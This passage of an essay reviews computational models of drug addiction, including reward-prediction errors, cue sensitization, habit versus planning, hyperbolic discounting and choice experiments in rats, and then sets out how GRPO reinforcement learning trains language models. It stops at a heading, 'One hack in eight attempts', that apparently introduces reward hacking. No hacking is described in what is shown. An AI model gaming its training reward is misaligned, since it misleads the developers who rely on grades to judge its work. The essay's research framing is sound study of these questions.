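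Redish also attached a cost to each choice. Raising the cost by 0.1 reduced the agent's choices of an ordinary reward by about 15% of the cost-free level, but reduced its drug choices by only about 8% (slopes of −1.5 and −0.8). Economists call demand inelastic when it responds weakly to price. In the model, demand for the drug becomes more inelastic with use because the drug's value to the agent keeps growing while the cost stays fixed.

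These results resemble some findings from real users, who choose cocaine over money less often as the sum rises. Some treatment programmes give patients vouchers for staying abstinent. On Redish's account, vouchers should work best early, before the drug's value far exceeds that of anything a clinic could offer.

Redish contrasted his model with the economists Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which users weigh the long-term consequences and still find it best to continue. In 2004 he thought their theory implied that demand for drugs would be about as elastic as demand for other goods. But Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, says Becker and Murphy's model also predicts growing inelasticity, so this prediction may not distinguish the two theories. They still differ on whether the user is making a mistake, because Redish's agent eventually turns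 down a larger reward for a smaller one.

### Can value grow without limit?

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value could keep growing forever in the brain, because the brain adapts to repeated drug use in ways that probably limit the drug's effect. He therefore ran a second version of the simulation in which every reward and every drug surge shrank by 1% with each dose. All values then stayed finite, and the agent behaved much as before.

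With the numbers used above, the floor could then add no more than 0.25 in total. But the value of food would also shrink, to only 0.37 after 100 doses, while the drug's learned value would never fall. A drug can therefore come to dominate choice because other rewards lose value, even if its own learned value doesn't grow without limit.

Abstinence is a harder problem for the model, because real drug habits last far longer than it predicts. Suppose the drug's learned value has reached 2 and the user starts walking past the dealer's corner without buying. No drug arrives, so the ordinary rule applies and the value falls by a tenth on each walk. After seven walks it is 0.96, which undoes the growth from 400 doses. Redish acknowledged that the simple decay of value is a poor model of extinction, the fading of a learned response when the reward stops, because such responses can return afterwards.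 He also noted that dopamine neurons pause much less strongly for a missing reward than they fire for an unexpected one. This asymmetry might slow the unlearning, but it would not explain why a response comes back.

### Testing the predictions

Redish predicted that an experienced user would have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and another at the drug. With food, the second surge disappears as the animal learns. An experiment on rats had already found that dopamine rose both at a cue for cocaine and after the cocaine itself. Aragona and colleagues confirmed the double surge in 2009, but they found the response to the cue in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the response to the drug in its outer shell. Redish's model has only a single error signal, δ.

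Keiflin and Janak report more support for the second surge. The dopamine response to cocaine persists after rats have learned to expect the drug, and it is the same size whether the rat or the experimenter triggers the injection. The timing of the response fits the model less well. Food produces a brief burst at the moment of delivery, while cocaine produces a delayed, long-lasting increase in the number and size of bursts, with no clear link to particular events. Steinberg's laser caused learning only when it coincided with the reward, so a diffuse increase may not produce much learning.

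The results of a 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues did not fit Redish's model. Rats learned to press two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If the rats compared each dose with what they expected, the remaining lever should have lost value. In Redish's model, it should have gained value, because even a smaller dose than expected produces a positive δ.

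The model also predicts that blocking cannot occur when the reward is a drug, since δ never reaches 0. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking did occur. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, suggest that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine keeps released dopamine active for longer but can inhibit the firing of dopamine neurons, while nicotine makes them fire in bursts. This explanation is disputable, because Keiflin and Janak cite recordings from awake rats in which cocaine increased burst firing.

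Jaffe and colleagues repeated the test with 134 rats, using either food or nicotine as the reward. In the blocked groups, a light or a tone accompanied the reward for ten daily sessions, and the researchers then added the other cue for four more. Afterwards the rats could press two levers, one of which only turned on the second cue. A rat with no interest in the cue would make about half its presses on that lever. Food-rewarded rats made 69% of their presses on it when the second cue was unblocked and 59% when it was blocked. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%.

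Nicotine appeared to abolish blocking, but neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue significantly more than chance, so there may have been little learning to block. Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked at the quarter of the blocked nicotine rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the corresponding food-rewarded rats, the share fell significantly, from 92% to 66%.

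This nicotine subgroup had only seven rats, so the test could easily have missed a real drop. The same lever was also active in both tests, so a rat that preferred that side would have scored highly for both cues. Redish treats the result as just what his model predicted, and adds that most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine. The group averages do not show normal blocking, because rats in the unblocked group learned no more about the second cue than the others did.

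Redish argues that most laboratory animals use drugs without being addicted, and that his model describes only the minority in which the value assigned to the drug keeps growing. Rats often work harder for cocaine than for saccharin, but most take saccharin when they can choose between the two. The minority that choose cocaine will also cross an electrified floor to get it. As of 2021, nobody knew whether these were also the rats that failed to show blocking. Until researchers test this, most of the evidence against the model can be discounted as coming from animals that weren't addicted.

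### Wrong values or amplified ones

Redish's model and the κ model can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. Suppose a drug is worth 1 and its cue has a pull of 2. In Redish's model, hundreds of doses have pushed the learned value up to 2, so the user has learned to overvalue the drug. In the κ model, the learned value is still 1, but sensitization or intoxication has doubled its effect.

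An inflated value should keep its pull until new experience corrects it, while the pull of an amplified value can rise or fall with the state of the brain. The salt and amphetamine experiments fit amplification by κ better, because the rats' responses to the cues changed with their state before they could learn anything new.

Redish's model also has trouble explaining craving that grows during abstinence, because learned value in the model cannot grow while the animal receives no drug. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, cites an experiment in which rats sought a drug more intensely the longer they went without it. κ, however, could rise during abstinence, for instance as tolerance faded and stopped masking sensitization.

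In the blocking experiment with the laser, by contrast, Steinberg's rats approached the sugar port in a test without stimulation. Their brains were no longer in the altered state, so the earlier bursts of dopamine must have changed what they had learned. Both mechanisms therefore seem to exist, at least for natural rewards under artificial conditions, but how much each contributes to addiction is much less clear.

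Keiflin and Janak report that after rats give themselves cocaine, the excitatory connections onto their dopamine neurons stay stronger for at least three months, compared with about a week after food. Sensitized animals also learn more quickly to work for drugs and for ordinary rewards. Robinson and Berridge would call this stronger "wanting", but a larger dopamine response could also be a stronger teaching signal, so sensitization alone doesn't favor either explanation. If the teaching signal does get stronger, D in Redish's model would grow with use, and the drug's value would rise in larger and larger steps instead of equal ones.

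Other evidence suggests that the response to the drug shrinks. *The neuroscience of drug reward and addiction* (Volkow, 2019) reports that taking the drug raises dopamine less in people with addictions, who may take more to make up for the gap between what the cues led them to expect and what they experience. The model could describe this if D shrank instead of staying constant. Under ordinary learning, repeated disappointment should also lower the value of the cues. Something must prevent this, perhaps Redish's floor or a high κ.

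Medical Xpress' *Perception—but not expectation—of reward is altered in people with cocaine addiction* (2023) describes a study by Konova and colleagues with a similar result. People with cocaine addiction expected rewards much as other people did, but their dopamine-linked signals were weaker when the rewards came. Weak signals could make it harder to learn from the consequences of drug use. This would also corrupt learning, but through too little δ rather than the excess in Redish's model.

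Willuhn and colleagues found in 2014 that rats whose cocaine intake had escalated over many days had much smaller dopamine responses to a cocaine cue. This result is hard to explain with either account. Redish's model predicts a growing response, because the error at the cue increases with the drug's learned value, and a sensitized system should also respond strongly. Keiflin and Janak suggest that dopamine errors may matter most while drug-seeking is developing, and perhaps again after withdrawal.

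### Later models

*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) extends Redish's model with a reward threshold that rises after long drug use, so later rewards must be larger to exceed it. The change allows blocking to occur with cocaine, as Panlilio found it does, and also makes the simulated user more impulsive about other rewards.

Redish's original agent has no inner conflict, because it takes the drug only when the drug has the highest value or is chosen by chance. Keiflin and Janak point out that many people in treatment know that using is not their best option. They describe a 2013 model by Keramati and Gutkin in which the brain values the same behaviour at several levels, from the decision to have a cigarette down to the movement of reaching for the packet. These values are consistent for food, but a drug makes the value of the small actions grow far beyond the value of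 the decision. A person can therefore put a low value on smoking and still reach for the packet.

A persistent error may not require a drug. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2021) simulates someone who goes to the same pub after work every day, in ten steps from clearing the desk to ordering a beer. After years, the person's brain represents each step only by how close it is to the beer, and can no longer revise that representation. The value of every step then depends on a single number, w, which starts at 1, the value of the beer.

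Now the person begins to resist, and at each step stays put three times out of four. Each delay produces a small negative δ, which lowers w. When the person gives in, the beer is better than w predicts, so δ is positive and pushes w back up. This repeats every evening. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step and a learning rate of 0.5, the equations give an error of about 0.4 at the beer each time. A learner with a separate value for each step would have no lasting error there.

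The result resembles Redish's D, but it comes from a fault in how the learner represents the world, so it could apply to gambling or to an artificial agent given a drug-like reward. In this model, resisting and then giving in makes the reward more surprising, which might help explain why partly successful attempts to quit are so hard to sustain. The simulation cannot show that anyone's brain forms such a rigid representation.

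Manu criticises both main theories for relying too heavily on dopamine, citing mice that lacked dopamine but still came to prefer cocaine. She also argues that temporal-difference models leave out drug users' planning and cannot explain why people start using drugs. Neither theory, she says, explains why many people recover without treatment; incentive-sensitization theory, for instance, treats sensitization as lasting and offers no way to reverse it.

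Her claim that temporal-difference models cannot explain relearning is too strong. Redish's agent takes less of the drug when the alternative improves, and it unlearns the drug's value, though too quickly, once the drug stops coming. But the model gives the agent no reason to stop while the drug is still available and nothing better is on offer, as people do when they resolve to quit.

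## How wanting prevails over considered goals

The agent in Redish's 2004 model had a single value for each action and acted on it. As Redish explains, theorists of decision-making now tend to think instead that several systems in the brains of people and other animals compete to control action, and that these systems can value the same action differently. On this view, a person can want to stay sober and still reach for a drink without having changed her mind.

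### Planning, habit and response to cues

A rat that presses a lever for cheese may be planning or acting from habit. If it is planning, its brain has stored the fact that the lever produces cheese, so the value of pressing depends on how good cheese is now. If it is acting from habit, its brain has stored only how well pressing has turned out, not what pressing produces.

A rat that plans and a rat that acts from habit both press a lever for cheese, so researchers tell them apart by making the cheese unappealing. They pair it with lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick, and then offer the lever again. They usually deliver no cheese during this test, so the rat cannot learn from tasting it again. Suppose good cheese is worth 10 and sickening cheese −5. The planning rat now values pressing at −5 and does not press. The habitual rat starts the test with its stored value of 10, so it presses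 for cheese it no longer wants.

Rats tend to plan after a little training and act from habit after a lot, though damage to particular brain areas can change this. Planning is slower than habit but adjusts at once to new information, whereas habit changes only through further experience of the action.

A Pavlovian system instead attaches ready-made responses, such as approaching, salivating or running away, to cues that have come to predict something important. If a light always comes on before the cheese, the rat may approach the light even though this gains it nothing, as sign-tracking rats do with a lever. As the salt experiment showed, such a response can adjust as quickly as a plan does, so spoiling the reward may not reveal whether a behavior is Pavlovian or planned.

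### Habits that form too fast

Cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol can make animals persist with an action after its reward has lost value. Some researchers conclude that addiction is a shift from planning to habit. Redish describes a 2010 model by Piray and colleagues in which drugs disrupt the valuation of plans and speed up habit learning. In the model, both effects come from changes in dopamine function in the nucleus accumbens after long drug use.

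Fast learning could make a habit strong before the user has discovered most of the harm the drug does. At a learning rate of 0.1, a habit's value needs 22 repetitions to reach 90% of the reward it is tracking, but at a rate of 0.3 it needs only seven.

Habit explains some lapses well. Robinson and Berridge retell the psychologist Guthrie's story about telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. Guthrie had always lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so again without noticing.

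A smoker who lights up absent-mindedly can put the cigarette out once they notice, but people with addictions often continue while fully aware of what they are doing. Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that this quality sounds like intense motivation, in which case "wanting" explains the behavior and habit adds little. Robbins has suggested instead that the urge resembles the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which are probably not motivated. Robinson and Berridge doubt that anyone experiences drug seeking as a tic.

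Their strongest objection to explaining addiction as habit is that addicts improvise. A user without money or drugs has to raise the money, find a seller and negotiate a price, often in circumstances that change from day to day. A habit is a stored response to a familiar situation, so it cannot solve new problems. Habit may still explain the last steps once the user has the drug, such as pouring the drink.

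Robinson and Berridge also object that researchers often call any action a habit if it continues after the reward has lost value, even though an action driven by excessive "wanting" could continue too. Many researchers take the growing involvement of the dorsolateral striatum, which they see in brain recordings, as a sign of habit, but this region also contributes to the pull of cues, and damage to it reduces that pull.

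Evidence from people gives habit theory little support. Hogarth and Field (2020), in *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, reviewed four experiments that made alcohol or tobacco less attractive, for example by letting people have their fill or showing them health warnings. Habit theory predicts that more dependent users would keep choosing the drug anyway, but they were no less sensitive to the change than less dependent users in any of the four experiments. All four tested students, so the results may be weak evidence about people who have used a drug heavily for decades.

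### Values that grow from decision to movement

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) explains the conflict by dividing an action into levels of detail. For example, making tea includes boiling water, which includes reaching for the kettle. In the model, the brain keeps a separate value for the same action at each level. The abstract levels correspond to the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the detailed levels correspond to more dorsal regions. Dopamine connections spiral from the ventral regions to the dorsal ones, so learning at each level influences the next level down.

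This arrangement normally speeds up learning. The most abstract level treats the whole plan as one step and learns its value quickly. The lower levels can then learn from that value, and the reward does not have to work its way back through every movement. In simplified form, the prediction error at the end of an action is:

δ(level) = Q(level above) + D − Q(level)

Q is the value of the action at a given level. D is the drug's own dopamine surge, as in Redish's model, and is 0 for food. A level stops learning when δ reaches 0, that is, when its value equals the value one level up plus D. So every level ends with the same value for food, while for a drug the value grows by D with each step down.

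Keramati and Gutkin simulated a reward worth 10 at first, and then added a punishment of 16. The table applies these figures to five levels. It uses a D of 2 for illustration and leaves out any surge at the top level.

| Level | Food | Food with punishment | Drug | Drug with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the decision) | 10 | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | 10 | −6 | 12 | −4 |
| 3 | 10 | −6 | 14 | −2 |
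| 4 | 10 | −6 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 (the movements) | 10 | −6 | 18 | 2 |

At the top of the decision hierarchy, the user correctly judges that the drug is no longer worth taking, but at the bottom, the movements that lead to it still have a positive value. Keramati and Gutkin use this difference to explain a "self-described mistake" seen in experiments, in which addicts work hard for a drug they rate as worth little.

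Movements with inflated values matter only if they control behaviour. In the model, the level with the most certain value estimates takes control. At first this is the abstract level, because it learns fast, but it represents the world coarsely, and the detailed levels' estimates become more certain with long practice. Punishment therefore deters the user early on, before strong low-level values have formed, but not after years of use. Similarly, rats keep seeking cocaine despite punishment only after prolonged use.

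The model also avoids a problem with Redish's, which sets a minimum for the prediction error. Without that minimum, the drug's value at every level eventually stops rising, and blocking can occur with cocaine, as it did in Panlilio's experiment.

Keramati and Gutkin find further support in an experiment by Willuhn and colleagues, who recorded dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. A cocaine cue raised dopamine in the ventral striatum after very little training, but in the dorsolateral striatum only after extensive training. Damage to the ventral striatum abolished the dorsolateral response on the same side of the brain. These results fit the idea that a signal passes from abstract levels to detailed ones. They don't show that the drug's value is higher at the detailed levels, and the training was too short to make the rats compulsive.

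A better test would add punishment after long cocaine use. The model predicts that the cue would then lower dopamine below normal in the ventral striatum while still raising it in the dorsolateral striatum. This prediction assumes that the brain treats punishment as negative reward, which researchers dispute.

The model also offers an explanation of relapse. Treatment may return control to the abstract levels without erasing the values learned at lower levels, so stress or a single dose could bring the old behaviour back. Redish's agent, by contrast, soon unlearns the drug's value. But the hierarchical model faces the same objection as habit theory. Overvalued movements could explain why someone takes a cigarette from a packet on the table, but not easily why someone crosses a city to find an unfamiliar dealer, because that requires an abstract plan and the drug's value is low at the abstract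 level.

### Preferences that reverse as the drug gets closer

A person can also break a resolution without any disagreement between systems. People and other animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and a hyperbolic curve describes this well:

V = r / (1 + kd)

Here r is the size of the reward, d is the delay, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose a woman can have a drink at 8 p.m., worth 4 to her, or wake with a clear head at 6 a.m., worth 10. Let k be 0.5 per hour.

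| Time | Value of the drink | Value of the clear head |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 2 p.m. | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 6 p.m. | 2.00 | 1.43 |
| 8 p.m. | 4.00 | 1.67 |

In the morning she prefers the clear head and resolves not to drink. At about 3.20 p.m. she values the two equally, and after that she prefers the drink, although she has learned nothing new about alcohol or hangovers. The next morning, with the drink in the past, she can make the same resolution for the following night.

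Temporal-difference models instead discount value exponentially, by a fixed proportion for each unit of time, following the curve e^(−kd). With k at 0.1, the woman would value the clear head 92% as much as the drink whether she compared them at 8 a.m. or 8 p.m., so she would have planned to drink all along. An exponential discounter can make bad choices, but her preference between two rewards with fixed dates does not reverse merely because time has passed.

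How steeply she discounts also affects whether she drinks. If k in the hyperbolic formula were 0.1, the clear head would be worth 5 even with the drink in front of her, and she would keep her resolution. Redish reports that addicts discount particularly steeply and that steeper discounting predicts relapse. Hogarth and Field cite a related finding that reminders of the next day's responsibilities may have less effect on how much more dependent people say they would pay for a drug.

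The discounting account is often hard to separate from incentive salience. For example, the flight attendants who craved a cigarette towards the end of a flight were getting closer in time to smoking and also meeting cues for it. But discounting alone does not explain why a photograph or a familiar street can produce a craving when the drug is no nearer than before.

### Cocaine or sweet water

Rats can't report a resolution, but researchers can test their response to the same drug in different ways. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose eight times a day between a cocaine infusion and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. The rats were not hungry or thirsty, yet 94% preferred the saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold, to just under the level that causes convulsions, did not change this preference.

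Lenoir and colleagues then tested 11 rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks and had more than tripled their intake. None preferred cocaine to saccharin. Other rats had come to run about much more on cocaine, the usual sign of sensitization, but they also chose saccharin. These results are a serious problem for any theory in which repeated surges of dopamine are enough to make a drug irresistible, but less of a problem for a theory in which this happens only to a vulnerable minority.

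The preference for saccharin seems to contradict other evidence that cocaine is a powerful reward. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) gave 29 rats two tests. In one, each reward required three more lever presses than the last, and the researchers recorded the number of presses per reward at which a rat gave up. That number was about twice as high for cocaine as for saccharin. In the other test, the rats chose between the two rewards, and only five preferred cocaine.

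Redish suggests the two tests engage different systems. Pressing one lever repeatedly probably draws on habit, while choosing between two levers probably draws on planning. The habit system may value cocaine more highly than the planning system does. If so, a drug could control an animal's behaviour in one situation and lose that control when the situation changed.

Cantin and colleagues found that a simpler explanation, cocaine's stimulant effect, accounts for much of the gap. A rat that has just taken several doses presses more vigorously whatever the reward is worth. When they made another group of rats wait ten minutes after each reward, so that the stimulation could wear off, the rats worked no harder for cocaine than for saccharin. But these rats still strongly preferred saccharin when offered both, so the stimulant effect does not explain the whole gap.

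Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how researchers count. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) describes an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues with heroin and saccharin. When only one reward was available at a time and each required one press, rats took about 14 doses of heroin or 50 helpings of saccharin. When saccharin required 32 presses, they took only six helpings. If rats took the two rewards in the same proportions when both were available, heroin would make up 22% of their rewards when each required one press and 70% when saccharin required 32. The actual figures were about 30% and 70%.

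When each saccharin reward required more lever presses, however, the rats still made more than 90% of their presses for saccharin. Counting rewards would therefore suggest that they preferred heroin, while counting effort would suggest that they preferred saccharin. Their choices were close to what the separate tests predicted, so we need not suppose that a second system had taken over.

Later experiments also cast doubt on the idea that offering a choice makes a rat plan. In *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards*, Vandaele, Lenoir and colleagues (2021) reasoned that weighing two options should take longer than responding to one. Rats with little training were indeed slower to press for saccharin when the cocaine lever was also present. After long training, this delay largely disappeared, and rats that chose cocaine did so faster than when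 cocaine was the only option.

The rats' abstinence can itself be a habit. Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed (2019), in *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative*, trained thirsty rats that preferred water to cocaine, then let them drink their fill before the test. At first the rats kept choosing water they no longer needed, and they switched to cocaine only after repeated experience of the change. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, found a similar persistence with saccharin. A rat that turns down cocaine therefore may not have judged the alternative to be better.

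Delay may be another reason rats choose saccharin over cocaine. Saccharin reaches the tongue in under two seconds, while Lenoir and colleagues saw no reaction to cocaine for about six seconds. They found that delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds only slightly weakened the preference for it. However, *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, a 2025 study of cocaine and sucrose, cites other experiments in which changing the delay shifted rats' choices towards the drug.

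Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of experiments and found that 16 of 184 rats chose cocaine over saccharin. Even among the rats with the heaviest past cocaine use, fewer than 15% did. The rats that preferred cocaine drank as much saccharin as the others when it was the only option, so they did not dislike it. Three of them kept choosing cocaine when they were hungry and the alternative was sugar. Three animals are too few to establish much, but their behaviour looks more like addiction than that of rats that take cocaine when they have no alternative.

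The saccharin experiments show that a rat's hard work for a drug when no other reward is available is poor evidence that it would choose the drug over an alternative. They do not show that rats in general can easily forgo drugs, because the result depends on which rewards are offered. Kearns describes rats that chose alcohol over the company of another rat about 80% of the time.

### Choice or compulsion

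Some psychologists and philosophers, including Gene Heyman and Hanna Pickard, argue that people with addictions choose to take drugs. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction*, set out the evidence for this view. Addicts use less when worried about money, arrest or being a good parent, and an irresistible desire should not respond to such incentives. Most addicts also eventually quit, often without help. For example, Cantin and colleagues note that about 90% of the American soldiers who used heroin heavily in Vietnam stopped when they came home.

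Hogarth and Field make the most detailed experimental case that addicts pursue drugs as a goal, and do so because they value drugs more than the alternatives. They reviewed 27 studies in which drug users chose between a drug and another reward, often by earning points or picking pictures. In all 27, users who were more dependent chose the drug more often. But when researchers made the drug a less attractive choice, for example by delaying it or improving the alternative, dependent users adjusted their choices at least as much as others in all four studies that tested this.

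Findings in the same review challenge theories based on cues, such as incentive-sensitization theory, which predicts that cues should have an unusually strong pull on addicts. In seven studies, pictures of a drug made people choose it more often, but the effect was not larger in more dependent users in any of them. The effect also disappeared when the experimenters told participants that the pictures did not make the drug more likely to arrive. However, six of the seven studies used students, and a picture on a screen is a weak substitute for a real-world cue such as the corner where a dealer sells.

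Robinson and Berridge accept that addicts respond to incentives and often resist. They describe addiction as a motivational compulsion, which "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". They distinguish this from the compulsion in Aristotle's example of a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens. They compare addiction to starvation. A starving person can refuse food for a time, perhaps for a good reason, but food fills her thoughts and becomes harder and harder to turn down.

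On this view, a strong urge can lead to relapse even if a person almost always resists it. If she has a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, her chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. She would look self-controlled on almost any given day but would probably still relapse. Stress or excitement could also lower her chance of resisting just when she most needed to resist.

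Henden and colleagues take a position between the two. They point out that psychiatrists can call behaviour compulsive even when the desire behind it is not irresistible. In one treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a patient who fears contamination from dogs repeatedly pats a dog, waiting longer each time before she washes. The treatment would be impossible if she had no control over washing. Henden and colleagues argue that addiction likewise leaves people able to choose otherwise but greatly increases the effort it takes.

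Much of the evidence fits both views. Hogarth and Field infer the value of a drug from how often people choose it, but excessive "wanting" would also make people choose it more often. Their studies are good evidence against fixed, automatic responses, but weaker evidence against Robinson and Berridge's theory that the value itself is distorted. To separate the two views, researchers would have to measure what people judge the drug to be worth without relying on their choices.

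### A goal that loses

Choosing a drug, even very often, does not by itself mean that wanting has overridden a person's goals. In a 1971 essay on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, so when he takes the drug, he acts against a will he regards as his own. Frankfurt's willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it faded. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire moves him.

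Only the unwilling addict has his goals overridden, because only he endorses a goal that loses to his desire for the drug. The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton might all take the same drug equally often, so counting doses could not tell them apart. Redish's simulated agent is closest to the wanton, since it has values but no attitude towards them.

The second goal must also be present when the agent acts against it. The woman who resolves at breakfast not to drink and then prefers the drink at 8 p.m. may simply have changed her mind, and hyperbolic discounting by itself describes only that change. Guthrie still had his goal when he lit the cigarette but was not attending to it, whereas an unwilling addict can be fully aware of the goal and act against it. Henden and colleagues note that some addicts say they do not want the drug while they are taking it, which is hard to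 explain as a change of mind.

Addicts' statements that they want to quit are not always reliable. Some critics suspect that addicts say this so that others will blame them less, or because they have deceived themselves. Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence. Someone who hands her money to a relative or moves away from her dealer has acted on the goal of staying sober, so if she later relapses, she did have a goal that the craving could override.

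The winning goal can also come from planning rather than from some cruder system. Redish points out that an addict who robs a shop to buy drugs is not following a well-practised habit. Craving may depend on planning, because a person craves something in particular and so has to represent it. Planning can also go wrong without any craving, as when a teenager starts smoking because he believes it will make him attractive.

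"Wanting" could direct planning by changing how much an outcome is worth, without changing the reasoning. Suppose a drug user has a plan with a one-in-four chance of getting a drug, and a quiet evening at home is worth 0.5 to her. If the drug is worth 1, the plan is worth 0.25 and she stays in. If a cue triples the drug's worth to 3, the plan is worth 0.75 and she goes out, though her estimate of the odds has not changed. A more skilful planner would find a better way to get the drug, as the Parkinson's patients who craved L-Dopa did when they found extra neurologists to prescribe it.

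## What made mammals vulnerable, and whether current training shares it

Drugs can disturb decision-making at several points, and different drugs may disturb different ones. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) defended a list of ten such points against other researchers' comments. They treat addiction as a malfunction of planning and habit, two systems that normally work well.

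| Vulnerability | How it can lead a person back to the drug |
|---|---|
| 1. Departure from the body's normal balance | Withdrawal creates a need that the drug relieves |
| 2. Shifted set points | After long use, the body regulates itself around the drugged state |
| 3. Reward-like signals | The drug produces pleasure directly |
| 4. Overvaluation in planning | The user expects the drug to be better than it is |
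| 5. Faulty search | The user keeps thinking of ways to get the drug and overlooks other options |
| 6. Misclassified situations | A gambler takes a near miss as a sign that a win is close |
| 7. Overvaluation in habit | The learned value of taking the drug outgrows its real worth |
| 8. Imbalance between the systems | Habit takes control when planning would reject the drug |
| 9. Excessively fast discounting | The next dose outweighs larger harms that come later |
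| 10. Changed learning rates | The user learns too quickly from the drug or too slowly from its harms |

Someone who drinks to stop the tremor of withdrawal has a different problem from someone who drinks because they give tonight more weight than tomorrow, and the two would probably need different treatment. Redish and colleagues acknowledged that more work was needed to learn whether their list helps clinicians identify and treat such groups.

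Several commentators objected that Pavlovian learning also produces actions. Redish and colleagues agreed, and added that it creates several further vulnerabilities. Leaving out Pavlovian learning was a large omission, because a list of vulnerabilities based only on planning and habit has no obvious place for sign-tracking or "wanting".

Other commentators traced addiction to social conditions. Redish and colleagues replied that these conditions act by changing the variables in a person's decisions. Unemployment, for example, might leave someone with fewer alternatives to a drug. This reply preserves the theory, but it also means nobody can judge a person's risk from the brain alone. The same person's risk can change with their surroundings, as it did for the soldiers who gave up heroin after leaving Vietnam.

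### Eight useful features and how they fail

Some of the ten vulnerabilities could affect any agent that plans. A chess program, for example, can search the wrong moves or misjudge a position. The experiments on dopamine, cues and choice point to eight more specific features of mammals, or of their circumstances, that are useful in ordinary life but fail when a drug is available.

The brain learns from signals that indicate useful events. Sweetness indicates energy, and an animal tastes it within seconds, whereas the benefit of a meal takes hours to arrive. But the signal can occur without the event. Lenoir's rats preferred saccharin to cocaine, neither of which nourished them.

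Dopamine reaches many parts of the brain, so a single prediction error can drive learning in several regions at once. But a drug can add a dopamine surge that prediction does not cancel, which Redish's model represents with the term D.

A cue's pull also depends on the state of the body. This helps an animal that is short of salt, but it also lets intoxication or sensitization strengthen the pull of a drug cue. Zhang's model represents this effect with κ.

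Mammals also have several systems for controlling their actions. Planning handles new situations, while habit and Pavlovian responses save time. With several systems, though, a drug can rank high in one and low in another.

Animals learn throughout their lives, largely from experience they choose. This helps them adapt to a new territory. The same process can entrench addiction, because someone who spends most evenings with other users learns a lot about drugs and little about the alternatives. But choice can also protect people. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some people who are already addicted take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

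Discounting future rewards makes sense for an animal that may not live to collect them. But steep discounting makes drugs more attractive, because their harms mostly come later.

Evolution determined which signals act as rewards long before anyone purified cocaine or made a syringe. Because animals inherit these rewards, they don't each have to discover what keeps them alive. But natural selection takes many generations to change these rewards, so they cannot adjust to a hazard that appears within one lifetime.

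The eighth feature is that learning lasts. A rat that remembers where it found food last year will find it faster this year. But sensitization lasts too, so removing the drug does not restore the brain to its earlier condition.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers usually then train it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next, and one common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls it the workhorse of training on tasks that a program can check. The leading AI companies disclose only part of how they train their models, so any comparison with addiction must rely mostly on published methods.

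Developers begin by preparing tasks. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents. The system uses a task description and a snapshot of a software project to build a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands. It selects tasks from a variety of projects and considers their difficulty for the current model.

The model then attempts the same task several times, often eight or sixteen. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A grader scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It may compare final answers for mathematics and run tests for code.

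Next, the training program works out how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the scores differ. An attempt with a positive advantage scored above the group's average. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in that attempt more likely in the same context and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely. The method also limits the size of each change and usually penalizes drifting too far from the original model.

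Developers often vary this recipe. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to build machine-learning programs, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and it omits the penalty for drifting. Each batch contains eight tasks with eight attempts at each, and training stops after 100 updates.

Once developers have trained, tested and released a model, its weights normally stay fixed. A deployed agent may still save notes about its work, but reading them later changes the text it is responding to, not its weights.

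### One hack in eight attempts

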